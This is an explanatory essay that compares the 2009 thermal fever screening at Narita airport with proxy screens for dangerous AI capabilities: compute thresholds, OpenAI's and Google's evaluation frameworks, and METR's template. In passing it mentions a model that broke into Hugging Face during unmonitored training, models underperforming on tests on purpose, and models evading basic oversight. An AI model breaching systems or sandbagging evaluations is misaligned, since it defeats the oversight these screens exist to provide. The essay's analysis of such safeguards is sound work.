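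It is harder to say how many fevers the medicine hid. One of the six infected travellers who had taken medicine had a temperature of 38.0°C or more, compared with one of the three who had taken none. The six included a child who had taken an antibiotic. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Nishiura and Kamiya also compare the 22.2 per cent of these nine travellers who had a fever with the 94 per cent of American patients who did, and suggest that medicine may have reduced the risk of fever by 76 per cent. That calculation attributes the whole difference to medicine, but the American patients were not a sample of travellers, and four of the nine at Narita had taken no fever-reducing drug.

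People with the highest fevers are also the least likely to fly. Priest and colleagues note that travellers are by definition not severely unwell, so figures from hospital patients overstate how common fever is at an airport. A quarter of Singapore's patients did board while ill, but the researchers did not record how many had a fever at the time.

### Fevers that the cameras did not register

Doctors define a fever by core temperature, the temperature inside the body, but a thermal camera measures infrared radiation from the skin and converts it into a skin temperature. The total radiation from a surface rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a fever that warms the skin from 35°C to 36°C increases the radiation by only about 1.3 per cent.

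Skin temperature also varies much more than core temperature. Hausfater, Zhao and colleagues (2008), in *Cutaneous Infrared Thermometry for Detecting Febrile Patients*, measured the temperatures of 2,026 patients in a Paris emergency department with an infrared thermometer held 20 centimetres from the forehead and with an ear thermometer. Both methods gave an average of 36.7°C, but the forehead readings ranged from 32.0°C to 42.6°C and had a standard deviation of 1.7°C, compared with 0.6°C for the ear readings.

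Part of this variation was systematic. The forehead reading fell relative to the ear reading by 0.012°C for each additional year of age and by 0.04°C for each degree drop in outdoor temperature. By these estimates, a 70-year-old's forehead reading on a 5°C day would be about 1.4°C lower than that of a 20-year-old with the same ear temperature on a 25°C day, which is more than the difference between a normal temperature and a mild fever. The study tested a hand-held device, but its authors argue that the result applies to any device that measures skin temperature, including cameras.

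Accuracy also depends on the camera's distance and angle. A study cited by Perpetuini and colleagues recommends placing the camera 80 to 120 centimetres from the face and aiming it straight at the inner corner of the eye, where skin temperature follows core temperature most closely. At Narita the cameras were 3 to 19 metres from passengers. Room temperature also varied with the gate and the route through the building, and Nishiura and Kamiya could not measure it for each passenger.

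Cameras perform much better in controlled conditions. In *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography* (2020), Zhou, Ghassemi and colleagues tested two cameras on about 540 people at an American university health centre. Participants waited indoors for 15 minutes, took off their glasses and sat 60 to 80 centimetres from the camera in a room kept at 20 to 24°C. Each picture included an object at a known temperature so that the researchers could correct for drift. According to Perpetuini and colleagues, the best configuration detected 85 per cent of fevers and correctly identified 89 per cent of people without one. The forehead was a clearly worse guide than the inner corners of the eyes or the hottest point on the face.

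An airport cannot ask tens of thousands of passengers a day to sit still for 15 minutes. Jaspreet Pannu's letter about *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* cites an earlier study under similarly controlled conditions, in which forehead readings explained 41 per cent of the variation in core temperature. At Narita, camera readings explained about 20 per cent of the variation in underarm temperature. Some of that gap is probably because the Narita sample left out most passengers with normal temperatures.

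Cameras pointed at a crowd may miss even more. Zhou and colleagues mention an airport study by Cho and Yoon, in which screening found six feverish travellers among more than 350,000. If one traveller in 200 had a fever, as Priest and colleagues found on flights into Christchurch, New Zealand, there would have been about 1,750. The true number may have been much lower, but a gap this large suggests that the cameras missed most of the feverish travellers.

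The choice of equipment matters too. Perpetuini and colleagues describe a hospital comparison of three commercial systems, in which two distinguished feverish patients from others well and the third did clearly worse. *Clinical Use of Infrared Thermography*, a 2026 review, reports that sensitivity for fever ranges from about 60 to 90 per cent across studies, partly because devices, settings and thresholds differ. Narita's sensitivity of 50.8 per cent is below that range.

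### The choice of alarm threshold

The camera readings of feverish and healthy people overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some of them. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, and raising it does the opposite. An airport can improve both at once only by using a better instrument or measuring under better conditions.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher reading than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For detecting fever, the area was 0.95 to 0.97 for the best facial regions in the university study, but only 0.70 to 0.74 at Narita.

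A published sensitivity is one point on a curve of sensitivity against specificity, and it depends on the threshold chosen. Nishiura and Kamiya chose the threshold that maximised the sum of the two, which is why the cameras seem to detect 51 per cent of fevers at 38.0°C but 70 per cent at 38.5°C. The areas under the two curves are almost the same, but the point chosen for 38.5°C has a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity, 63.6 per cent compared with 81.7 per cent for 38.0°C.

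Their rule gives equal weight to each percentage point of sensitivity and specificity, which may not suit border screening. A missed infected traveller can start a chain of infections, whereas a false alarm delays a healthy passenger by a few minutes. That favours a low threshold. But healthy passengers vastly outnumber infected ones, so each lost point of specificity sends many more people to the nurses.

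A temperature threshold also cannot separate influenza from other causes of fever. During the five months of the camera study at Narita, the quarantine station diagnosed 30 travellers with dengue, 28 with malaria and 15 with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease. It confirmed no cases of the new influenza among more than nine million arrivals, although Nishiura and Kamiya think substantial numbers of infected people entered undetected.

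### The Christchurch study

Measuring a screen's sensitivity directly requires testing people it does not flag. Priest and colleagues did this at Christchurch airport in 2008, the year before the pandemic. From 21 August to 12 September, they studied passengers and crew on three- to four-hour flights from Australia. Of the 5,274 travellers who returned a health questionnaire, 823 reported at least one symptom, such as a cough, a sore throat or sneezing.

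The researchers invited everyone with symptoms to take part, along with a random half of all travellers. They took a thermal camera reading, an ear temperature, and nose and throat swabs from 1,275 people. Participants sat still about a metre from the camera with their glasses off, in a hall that stayed at 20.5°C, so cameras in ordinary use would probably do worse.

Swabs from 30 travellers tested positive for influenza. None of the 30 had an ear temperature of 37.8°C or above, and only two reached 37.5°C. Seven of the 1,275 travellers had a temperature of at least 37.8°C, but none of them tested positive for influenza. With 30 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of infected travellers with a fever runs from 0 to 12 per cent.

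Twenty-seven of the 30 infected travellers reported symptoms, though this share is higher than among infected travellers in general because the researchers sought out people who felt ill. Eleven had been ill for two days or less, when people usually shed the most virus. Priest and colleagues conclude that at least a third of the 30 were probably infectious, although they did not confirm this by growing the virus from the samples.

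The camera was reasonably good at detecting fever. With a threshold of 35.9°C on the front of the face, it flagged 29 per cent of all participants, including six of the seven travellers with a temperature of 37.8°C or above. The area under the curve for fever was 0.86, although this estimate is imprecise because it depends on only seven fevers. The camera was worse at detecting influenza infection, with an area of 0.66.

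With the threshold lowered to 35.4°C, the setting Narita later used, the camera flagged 26 of the 30 infected travellers (87 per cent), but also 61 per cent of the uninfected. If 1,000 travellers arrived and 20 of them had influenza, close to the rate in the study, the camera would flag about 17 of the 20 and about 600 of the other 980. Fewer than 3 per cent of those flagged would be infected.

A border service cannot swab 600 of every 1,000 people, so the obvious next step is to take the temperature of everyone the camera flags and swab only those with a confirmed fever. In Christchurch, this would have let all 30 infected travellers into the country, because the camera missed four and a thermometer check at 37.8°C would have cleared the other 26.

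The camera had flagged the 26 because their skin was warm, and the thermometer would have correctly shown that they had no fever. When a traveller must test positive on both tests, the two together can never catch more cases than either does alone. If both check for the same sign, the second test removes false alarms about that sign, including infected people whom the first flagged by luck. A low camera threshold then does little except give the nurses more work.

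A more accurate thermometer would not have solved the problem. For influenza, the area under the curve for ear temperature was 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Catching 87 per cent of infected travellers would have required a threshold of 36.2°C, a normal temperature for a healthy person, which would also have flagged 89 per cent of uninfected travellers.

The complete absence of fever in Christchurch does not apply to 2009, because 27 of the 30 infections were influenza B, which causes fever far less often than H1N1. If the volunteer figures applied, about three of 30 people with the Christchurch mix of infections would have a fever at some point, compared with about 11 of 30 people with H1N1. (Priest and colleagues quote the volunteer review's 35 per cent as the share of people with symptoms who had a fever, but the review's table counts everyone infected.) The three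 Christchurch travellers with influenza A all had temperatures below 37.2°C, but three people are too few to show much about the pandemic virus.

A second temperature check would have had a similar effect on the pandemic cases at Narita, where seven of the nine infected travellers had no fever. If officers had swabbed only passengers with a confirmed temperature of 38.0°C, they would have let those seven through. Officers caught these travellers because the rules also allowed swabs for respiratory symptoms, and doctors could pursue a case on other grounds, such as contact with a known patient.

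## How proxy screens for dangerous AI capabilities work

Governments and developers screen AI models in stages, much as Narita airport checked passengers with a thermal camera before using any thermometer or swab. Some laws cover models based on how much compute was used to train them. Developers then run automated tests on new models, or compare them with models they have already tested, and reserve most of the slow, expert-led testing for models that come close to a level they consider dangerous.

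### Training compute in law

Laws measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 317 years to reach that number, and 10,000 such chips would take less than 12 days.

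The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the line poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the model is exempted, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of models below the line don't have these duties, although most still have to document their models. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

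The threshold in US state law is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers with a model above that threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Act lets developers choose the tests. A company with no model above 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties under it.

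*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains why lawmakers chose compute as a proxy. Developers cannot train a model without compute, they can estimate the amount in advance, and others can verify it afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. The article describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and acknowledges that compute is an imprecise guide to danger.

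Planned training compute can be used to flag a model before it exists, when there is nothing yet to test. Japan similarly used a list of affected countries to select passengers before anyone took their temperature.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for which compute to count. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a developer spent 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ on the rest, its model would exceed the EU threshold under the Act's method, but not if only pre-training were counted.

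A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. The compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, training compute would grow from the EU's threshold to California's in 17 to 20 months.

Lawmakers also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a covered model would have counted as new.

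Compute thresholds also affect companies' internal procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the EU and California rules, applies to the models those laws cover. These models then go through automated tests, which come from an older OpenAI policy that does not depend on compute.

### OpenAI's automated tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability and defines two levels for each.

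| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
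| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI first checks for these levels with what it calls Scalable Evaluations, automated tests "designed to measure proxies that approximate whether a capability threshold has been crossed". The biology tests, for example, cover the information someone would need at each of five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The framework does not include the scores.

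The tests cover every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release, and AI agents that substantially advance what its systems can do, even if only its own staff will use them. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

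The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If a score is high, the group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and can recommend safeguards. It can also order a Deep Dive, which may involve outside specialists or laboratory studies. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action, or it can ask for a Deep Dive if it wants more evidence.

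According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they had. This is like an airport isolating feverish passengers without testing them for swine flu.

A negative result can also cover models that OpenAI later makes from the tested one. If a model did not cross a High threshold, versions made by fine-tuning it, compressing it or training another model on its outputs (distillation) ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the new version is significantly more capable. An updated or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability has to go through the tests itself.

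The framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would move part of the checking from finished models to models still in training. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report from 17 November, still uses the 2025 categories and levels.

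According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High for self-improvement. Sol's lower self-improvement rating makes little practical difference under the 2025 rules, because a High rating would require strong security controls that Sol's other ratings already require.

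### Expert-led follow-up

The screening tests and the follow-up differ mainly in speed and in how closely they imitate the real danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes common practice in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Developers can complete mostly automated comparisons within days. They then use one or both of two slower methods if a model is near a level of concern.

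A *bottleneck assessment* tests for a skill whose absence currently stops people from causing severe harm. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory technique holds novices back, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. Developers often use human experts' performance as the threshold. If novices with the model still do much worse than experts, the developer can take that as evidence that the obstacle remains. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings are worrying.

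A *threat simulation* covers a large part of an attack from start to finish. In biology, novices might attempt a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model's help and others with only ordinary resources. Because these studies are expensive and may not be feasible to repeat for every model, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the general level of risk.

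An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how little time there may be for follow-up. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity assessment for which testers got access on 26 October. They sent preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. They examined several variants, including one without biological safeguards, and found no distinct jump in biological capability over earlier models. They also found that, with its external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

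Expert-led tests of AI models measure dangerous capabilities more directly than automated questions do, but unlike a laboratory test for influenza, they still rely on substitutes for what they are meant to detect. SecureBio's assessment relied on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Threat simulations replace dangerous materials with safe ones and often give participants a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

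OpenAI's own further tests also use substitutes. In one exploratory test, the model had to develop new methods for predicting biological results. OpenAI calls performance on this test "a useful proxy" for the kind of scientific creativity that might lead to unanticipated threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). In another test, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation.

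### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Since April 2026, the framework has also included two lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight.

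Google assesses each new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those limited to a few trusted testers. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test for the specific threats Google has identified. Like OpenAI, Google tries to give the model suitable tools and computing power during testing.

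Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to allow for progress between assessments. Google does not publish actual scores in the framework, but suppose that a score of 80 marked the critical level and that Google expected scores to rise by 10 points before its next assessment. It would need an alert threshold of 70 or lower to get a warning in time. Japan's follow-up calls to arriving travellers served a similar purpose.

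When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response plan. The plan usually consists of security measures and limits on how people can use the model. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. A model that has reached none of the levels can go on to further development and release.

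Google relies more on indirect signs for later versions of a model. It looks at a version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run a lighter form of the early warning evaluations. A version needs a new full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine Google's earlier reasons for considering the model safe. Google may run the same check on models that are not at the frontier.

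To judge whether AI can automate AI research, Google can also check whether its own research has sped up, because it does not expect anyone to work much harder than its own staff at using AI to improve AI. But outsiders may try harder than Google's testers to get weapons advice from a model, so the company builds a margin into its tests for that risk.

### Comparison with models already tested

Google's check on later versions is an example of what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The developer runs the same benchmarks on a new model and on one it has already assessed. The new model can pass if it scores below a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it performs about as well as a model that was safe with certain safeguards and is given similar ones.

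Some benchmarks relate to a particular danger. LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biological research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark tests knowledge that might interest an attacker. Others test general knowledge and reasoning, on the theory that a model with much better general skills is likely to have gained dangerous ones too. Developers can also track how well a model predicts scientific text during training.

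If the new model outscores every earlier one but still seems far from a dangerous level, the developer may accept a modest improvement without further testing. A small gain may trigger a bottleneck assessment if the model seems closer to that level. Many developers also set in advance a rise in scores, or a length of time, after which they will test more thoroughly.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may deliberately send too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Unlike the airport cameras, which flagged only high temperatures, proxy screens can also prompt an investigation when a score is unexpectedly low, since the test may have been faulty or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

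Developers exempt some models even from this comparison. A developer with many research groups may set a compute threshold below which models need no capability assessment unless they have specialised abilities. The usual example is a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also commonly exempt models they expect to remain well below the frontier on general benchmarks.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has compared models with earlier versions to decide when to repeat a full assessment. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, required a full assessment when automated tests showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

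OpenAI now uses such a comparison to decide which models to monitor during training. Constantin reports that monitoring became mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol. The system checks every token, a small unit of text, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

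### METR's template for smaller developers

A company well behind the frontier may have no biosecurity or hacking experts of its own. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy from a research group that tests AI models, gives such companies a cheap way to find out when they need more thorough checks. A model passes if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below a set line on every general benchmark, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
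- It scores below a set line on every low-cost benchmark related to weapons, cyberattacks or AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the passing scores blank for each company to fill in, but it lists results for comparison. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 per cent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 per cent and the older GPT-4o 57.4 per cent. On another laboratory benchmark, the average expert scored 38.4 per cent, o1 33 per cent and GPT-4o 20 per cent. Each company would set its passing scores well below those of both the experts and these models.

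The screen flags a model if any one score reaches its threshold, so it is more sensitive than a screen that requires several positive results, such as a thermal camera followed by a thermometer. The example thresholds are tied to the best models of early 2024, so they do not rise as newer models improve. If a company instead compares a new model with its own latest one, the reference changes with each release.

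Scores below the lines are sufficient evidence of safety. If a model is flagged for scoring above them, the company must show that the model cannot do the tasks a dangerous capability would require, even after a serious effort to make it succeed. That effort could include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks and connecting it to useful tools. If the company cannot rule the capability out, it has to add protections or halt development and deployment until it can.

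The company repeats this process at least every six months and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. METR also recommends forecasting how much compute a model would need to cross the lines, so that the company can prepare.

### The screens side by side

The table matches each AI screen to the parts of the fever screen at Narita. Google has two rows because it screens later versions of a model differently from new models.

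| Screen | Target | Sign | Instrument | Alarm threshold | Follow-up | If unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narita, 2009 | Infection with the new influenza virus | Fever | Infrared camera | Skin reading of 35.4°C | Thermometer and examination, sometimes a swab | Traveller enters the country |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Training compute | Count of all training operations | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, then testing and risk reduction by the developer | No systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
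| California's Act | Catastrophic risk | Training compute | Count of training operations | 10²⁶ FLOP | Published risk framework, for large developers | No duties under the Act |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Performance on substitute tasks | Scalable Evaluations | Indicative thresholds, with no scores in the framework | Deep Dive, or safeguards straight away | Committee may recommend no further action |
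| Google, new frontier models | Critical capability level | Performance on tests of specific threats | Early warning evaluations | Alert threshold slightly below the critical level | Further analysis and a response plan | Further development and release |
| Google, later versions | Capability gain that undermines the earlier safety finding | Origin, size, inputs and outputs, general scores | Check for material capability change | A "material" increase, with no fixed number | New full assessment | Release without a new full assessment |
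| Comparison described by the Frontier Model Forum | Dangerous capability | Scores relative to a model already assessed | Mostly automated benchmarks | The earlier model's scores, sometimes with a margin | Bottleneck assessment or threat simulation | Same treatment as the earlier model |
| METR template | Hazardous capability | General and danger-related scores, type of training data | Low-cost benchmarks | Scores that the company fills in | Full capability evaluation | Development and release continue |

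## Dangerous capabilities in models that compute and general scores do not flag

The thermal cameras at Narita could not detect infected travellers who had no fever, even when the cameras worked perfectly. A compute threshold has the same weakness if developers can give a model a dangerous capability with little training compute. Capability follows compute fairly closely for most language models, but less closely for small models that learn from larger ones, and perhaps barely at all for models of DNA or proteins.

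### Why capability and training compute come apart

Scaling laws are measured relationships between the compute used in pre-training and how well a language model predicts new text. Each law applies to a particular model design and training method, and developers keep improving both. If the compute needed for some ability halves every year, a developer who needs 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach it in 2026 will need only 10²⁵, the EU threshold, in 2029.

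Through distillation, a small model can quickly gain some of a stronger model's ability by learning from its outputs, without repeating the stronger model's training. The EU counts the compute used to produce those outputs toward the small model's total, but the amount can be tiny. To write one token, a model performs roughly two operations for each of its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A model with a trillion parameters could therefore write a billion tokens of training text for about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the EU threshold.

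Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, through fine-tuning and similar methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that these methods can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training could then perform like one with between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵. At the time, fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, but developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. A model can also do more if it reasons at length before answering, and the compute this uses does not count towards its training total.

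Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, so that a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes instead of 60 and fits on a good laptop. This doesn't change the amount of compute used in training, so a compressed copy of a model above the threshold stays above it. But compression lets people run the model on their own computers, where no company can monitor what they do with it.

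### Puri's study of small models

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured how fast capability has spread to smaller models. For each of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard, Puri averaged the scores on six general tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. The highest average on the leaderboard was 52 per cent.

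Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data takes just as much compute to train. Developers often train small models on extra data, so the compute needed for a given score probably fell by less than tenfold. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests.

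Puri then estimated how much computing power criminals and propagandists would need to run small models. The study broke past campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and fake images down into the text, pictures and sound that a model would have to generate. Puri measured the computing power each piece required on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran simulations to account for uncertainty about the size of the campaigns. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign.

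These estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the work well enough, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. There is some evidence that they can:

- In one experiment, open language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.
- People recognised fake images from StyleGAN2, an image generator with fewer than a billion parameters, only about 60 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing.
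- Listeners did about as well with synthetic speech from a collection that includes the output of MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters.

All of these models would fall far below the legal thresholds. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore reach the EU's threshold, the lower of the two, only after training on about 240 trillion tokens, far more than developers use for a model of that size.

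Fraud and propaganda are serious harms, but compute thresholds are mainly meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks, and Puri's results do not show that small models can help build weapons. Lowering the thresholds would also be a poor way to stop fraud and propaganda. Several ordinary uses of AI that Puri measured, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, each took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop those uses.

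### Specialised biological models

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. Researchers used it to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built the most promising designs in the laboratory, and some produced working viruses (Igiogbe, 2026, *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*). Tom's Hardware reports 16 such viruses in *AI creates 16 new viruses that never existed in nature*.

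Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. By the same rule of six operations per parameter for each unit of data, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's. The EU presumption also covers only general-purpose models, so it might not apply to a DNA model like Evo 2 at any size. A 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

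Evo 2 has not been shown to have a dangerous capability. The viruses cannot infect people, and the researchers started from a well-studied natural one. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger who has studied bacteriophages, doubts that the designs were very new. The blogger compares the work to fine-tuning a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then prompting it with that poem's opening line. Arc also left certain viruses and other pathogens out of the training data, but this protection is weak for an openly shared model because anyone with the parameters can fine-tune it on the missing sequences.

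Evo 2 was among the largest biological AI models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Among the few whose papers gave enough detail to estimate training compute, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities that someone could misuse. If so, a lower compute threshold would catch the largest biological models but might miss the most dangerous ones.

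Models that compute and general scores do not flag rarely get other checks. Only 2.5 per cent of the models in the survey, about 30, had a documented risk assessment before release, and 60 per cent of those were large general-purpose language models. Among those language models, 95 per cent had some safeguard against misuse, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models in the survey. Most of the 1,196 models probably need no safeguards, since many do routine work such as designing drug molecules. A regulator would still need a way to identify the few that do need them, and the type of training data, which METR's template already uses, seems more promising for this than the amount of compute.

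Using a biological model takes expertise, which may keep many people from misusing one, but general-purpose models could weaken that barrier. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents built on language models can already manage the first steps of operating such tools. Testing a biological model or a general-purpose model alone could therefore miss what the two can do together.

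### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these limits. Heim and Koessler call compute "only a crude proxy" for capabilities and a cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter to decide which developers must report and test their models. The test results would then determine what safeguards a model needs. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly calls a compute threshold "at best" a first filter, because it may miss small harmful models and overload evaluators with large harmless ones.

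Compute has an important advantage over fever as a sign because it is hard to suppress. Cold medicine can lower a traveller's fever without curing the infection, but a developer who cuts training compute to stay below a threshold will normally get a less capable and somewhat less dangerous model. Distillation is more like the medicine, since it reduces compute by more than it reduces capability. But it requires a stronger model, which someone must first have trained, usually with a great deal of compute.

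The main argument for compute thresholds is therefore that they give regulators early warning. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article from late 2024, points out that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If that continues, a new dangerous capability will probably appear first in a model above the threshold. Regulators who require tests of all such models will learn about it early and can prepare before smaller models acquire it. If the tests find nothing dangerous at one scale, regulators can raise the threshold and concentrate on the next generation.

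Puri's data allow a rough estimate of how much warning this would provide. If the compute needed for a capability fell tenfold a year, as model size did in the study, a capability that first appeared at 10²⁶ FLOP would be available at 10²⁵ a year later. The delay could be longer, because the compute needed probably falls more slowly than model size, or shorter if a developer distils the larger model. Either way, the smaller models would not be flagged when they arrived.

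*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* deliberately leaves aside what to do at that point. Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower and to raise thresholds. They could be lowered as algorithms improve, so that they keep covering equally capable models. They could be raised because better algorithms and cheaper computing bring more small companies above any fixed threshold, and because tests may show that models just above it are harmless.

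Without a filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model. An article in Transformer argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no such risk, at a cost only the largest companies could bear. Alternatives such as a model's number of users are harder to use because nobody knows them until after release. For models that gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning or long reasoning, the article suggests also counting the compute used for those, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

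The argument about timing is much weaker for specialised biological models. A model trained on DNA can gain an ability before any larger language model has shown it, so testing the largest language models may give no warning.

### How closely general and dangerous capabilities go together

Screens based on general test scores work only if dangerous skills rise along with general ones. The evidence that they do is fairly good, though much of it is indirect. Luca Righetti notes in a post for METR (2026) that many benchmark scores "appear highly correlated across different domains". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which scores on safety tests often tracked general capability.

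Biology scores have risen along with general ones. SecureBio publishes an index of biological capability that uses the same method as a well-known index of general capability, and the leading models have outscored human experts on its tests. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate the difficulty of each test item and the ability of each model. They found that many items no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

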